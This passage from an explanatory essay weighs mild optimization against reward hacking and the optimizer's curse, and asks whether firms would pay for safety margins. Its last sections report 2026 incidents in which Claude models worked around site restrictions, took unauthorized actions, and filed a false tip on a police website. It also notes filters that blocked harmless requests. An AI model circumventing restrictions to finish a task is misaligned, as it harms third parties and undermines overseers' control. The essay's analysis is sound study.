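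But the firm will look for the point where its own results are best, without counting harm to others, and it has to find that point with a limited number of tests. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) proposes a method for limiting reward hacking that adjusts the system using a small number of examples whose true quality is known. Such a method can correct errors that occur in one answer out of 20, but a set of 1,000 examples would most likely not include a harm that occurs in one answer out of 100,000.

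When a firm does notice its software exploiting an error, it may prefer to repair the score. In the supplier example, the firm could add the shared plastics plant to the software's world model and go on choosing the cheapest pair. This costs less than giving up part of the savings on every plan. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a cycle that can follow, in which further optimization adapts to each repair. The cycle is tolerable if every failure is small enough to learn from, but it offers no protection from a very large first failure.

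*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a research survey, concludes that weaker optimization does not fix an unreliable score, and that even a better score fails under very aggressive optimization. A firm that wanted to be safe would therefore improve the score and also optimize less aggressively, while a firm that only wanted to fix the failures it had seen would usually have reason only to improve the score.

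### The optimizer's curse

The savings that a mild planner gives up may be partly imaginary. Suppose a firm compares three equally good plans, and its estimate of each plan's value is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of $1m. Each estimate is right on average, but the plan with the highest estimate is the one the firm has overestimated most, so a firm that picks it will overestimate its value by about $0.85m on average. James Smith and Robert Winkler gave this example in 2006 and named the effect the optimizer's curse. In a 2007 correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, they revised their figures and confirmed that the overestimate is smaller when the plans' true values differ.

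In the example with 10,000 plans, suppose that errors in the estimates account for half of the variance in estimated costs. The plan estimated at $92.3m will then cost $96.1m on average, and a plan from the best 1%, estimated at $94.7m, will cost $97.3m on average. Mild optimization therefore adds about $1.2m to the actual cost, instead of the $2.4m difference between the estimates.

This can change the firm's decision. If the firm would bear $20m of the damage from a fire and believes the worst-case figures, choosing from the best 1% saves it $1.9m and costs it $1.2m, so being mild becomes a form of self-insurance. If it thinks the chance of the harm is only 1%, it still loses about $1m by being mild.

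The curse alone does not make the mild plan cheaper. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the plan with the lowest estimate is still the best choice on average, even though it will tend to cost more than estimated. The standard remedy is to move each estimate toward the average. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one published a year later both do this with hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which treats the options as members of one group. A firm that applies the remedy evenly gets more accurate forecasts but chooses the same plan.

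The remedy does change the choice when some estimates are less reliable than others. An unfamiliar supplier's price may leave out costs that nobody has discovered, so the firm should move that estimate further toward the average than it would for a supplier it knows well. This makes strange plans less attractive and gives the firm some of the protection of mild optimization at no expected cost. But it helps only with errors in what the firm is trying to estimate. If the score leaves out fire safety, a more accurate cost estimate won't fix that.

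### Whether customers would pay for it

In the example without the optimizer's curse, the firm needed another $0.5m to make mild optimization worthwhile. A customer who would lose heavily if the plan went wrong might pay that much. Toyota similarly pays toward its suppliers' chip stocks, which it can check by having the chips counted. But a customer who receives goods on time cannot tell whether the supplier's software chose the cheapest plan or picked one at random from the best 1%.

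The supplier could make this easier to check by recording the list of plans, their scores and the random draw, and letting an auditor inspect the records. The auditor would also have to check that the list came from a distribution worth trusting and that the supplier had not repeated the draw until it got a cheap plan. Such an audit is possible for a large contract, but much harder than counting boxes in a warehouse.

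Customers will also pay only to avoid harm to themselves. The workers in the unsafe plant and the other firms that depend on it are not party to the contract. An insurer or a regulator would have to provide the incentive to protect them, and either would have the same difficulty in checking.

### How mildness differs from a buffer

Unlike a buffer, mild optimization takes up no space, ties up no capital and cannot become obsolete. Building up inventory reduced SIG's free cash flow at once, while a firm that makes its planner milder pays gradually through slightly more expensive plans. The firm can also try the idea on one product line for a month and measure the cost, so it risks less than Target did when it filled its warehouses.

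But the firm can end the experiment just as easily. To get rid of surplus lamps, a firm has to find buyers, and even Strabag had to use up its steel, whereas changing a setting from the best 1% to the best 0.1% takes a moment. In the example, that change reduces expected costs by $1.4m while raising the limit on harm tenfold. A manager short of a profit target could make it without outsiders noticing. Planners who already override their software when they think it is wrong would also be tempted to choose a cheaper plan further up the list.

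A mild planner's successes are also invisible. Toyota's competitors could see in early 2021 that its preparations had worked, but if a quantilizer doesn't choose a plan that would have ended in a fire, nobody learns that the plan was dangerous. The owner of a mild planner would see mostly uneventful years and a small, regular loss, and would have more and more reason to think the planner unnecessary.

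For these reasons, mildness would probably be easier to start than a buffer and harder to keep.

### What Anthropic did in 2026

AI companies offer more direct evidence, since they have already limited their own products for safety. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use on June 9, 2026, with separate AI systems, called classifiers, that check requests to the model. If a request seems to concern cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or to be part of an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic tells the user when this happens.

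Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and would catch some harmless requests. They affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but for the time being they covered most requests about biology and chemistry. Some users had complained about earlier filters that blocked harmless requests, according to Fortune (2026), so Anthropic had reason to expect stricter ones to annoy customers.

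The direct cost was probably small. Fable 5 costs twice as much as the Opus models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). If 5% of Fable's business went to Opus 4.8 and Anthropic charged the Opus price for it, revenue from Fable would fall by 2.5%. The loss would be larger if frustrated customers left.

Anthropic probably didn't give up any profit overall. It had restricted an earlier model of the same class to selected organizations and had said that wider access would depend on its safeguards. The safeguards allowed Anthropic to sell Fable 5 to everyone, which made more money than continuing to restrict access would have. They did cost something compared with selling the model without them, but a serious cyberattack carried out with Fable 5 would have damaged Anthropic as well as the victims. The safeguard against copying also protects Anthropic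 from competitors.

Anthropic planned from the start to narrow the safeguards. This only loosely resembles running down a buffer, because a classifier that stops catching harmless requests can still catch dangerous ones. Nothing in the announcement suggests that Anthropic would keep the extra strictness once it had better classifiers.

Sending requests to a weaker model limits what users can get help with, mainly to prevent misuse, and is not mild optimization in the strict sense. Fable 5 still optimizes as hard as before on the tasks it accepts. Anthropic also offers the same underlying model to selected partners as Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, and says the two perform essentially alike in sessions where no request goes to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 may be less able to find an extreme solution, but it too can search for the best one it can find, with no trusted distribution to limit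 the harm.

In October, Anthropic responded to a problem much closer to the one that mild optimization addresses, reporting that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. In one case, on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and that the police did not know of it until Anthropic told them.

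Anthropic described most of the incidents as "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. A system that pushes hard to finish its task will tend to do this if its objective gives the restriction too little weight. A milder system might have accepted an unfinished task as good enough.

Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*) until it is confident that it can control its agents (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*). This form of containment limits what Claude can reach during a test but doesn't change how hard Claude tries, so a persistent model could still look for ways around the remaining restrictions. Anthropic also said it was changing its training to make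 such behavior less likely. If the new training teaches Claude to stop when it cannot finish a task within the rules, it will come closer to mild optimization than either the suspension or the fallback to Opus 4.8.

The suspension applied to internal evaluations, not to the products that customers pay for. It slows research and makes tests less realistic. It came after the incidents and has a condition for ending, much like the stock that manufacturers built up after shortages.

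Anthropic had already given up more that summer, when it paused some training after earlier incidents of unauthorized actions. In those incidents, it had deliberately removed the models' usual cybersecurity safeguards for a test, and in one case another company had misconfigured the test environment, leaving it connected to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were slowing some releases and pausing some training, though neither was stopping altogether.

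A pause delays a company's next product, so it is the best evidence here that AI companies will make a real sacrifice for safety. They may not have expected to lose by pausing, though, because another incident could have brought lawsuits, regulation or the loss of customers. The leading companies also signed a joint letter on what they call "pacing". A company that slows down loses much less ground if its competitors slow down too.
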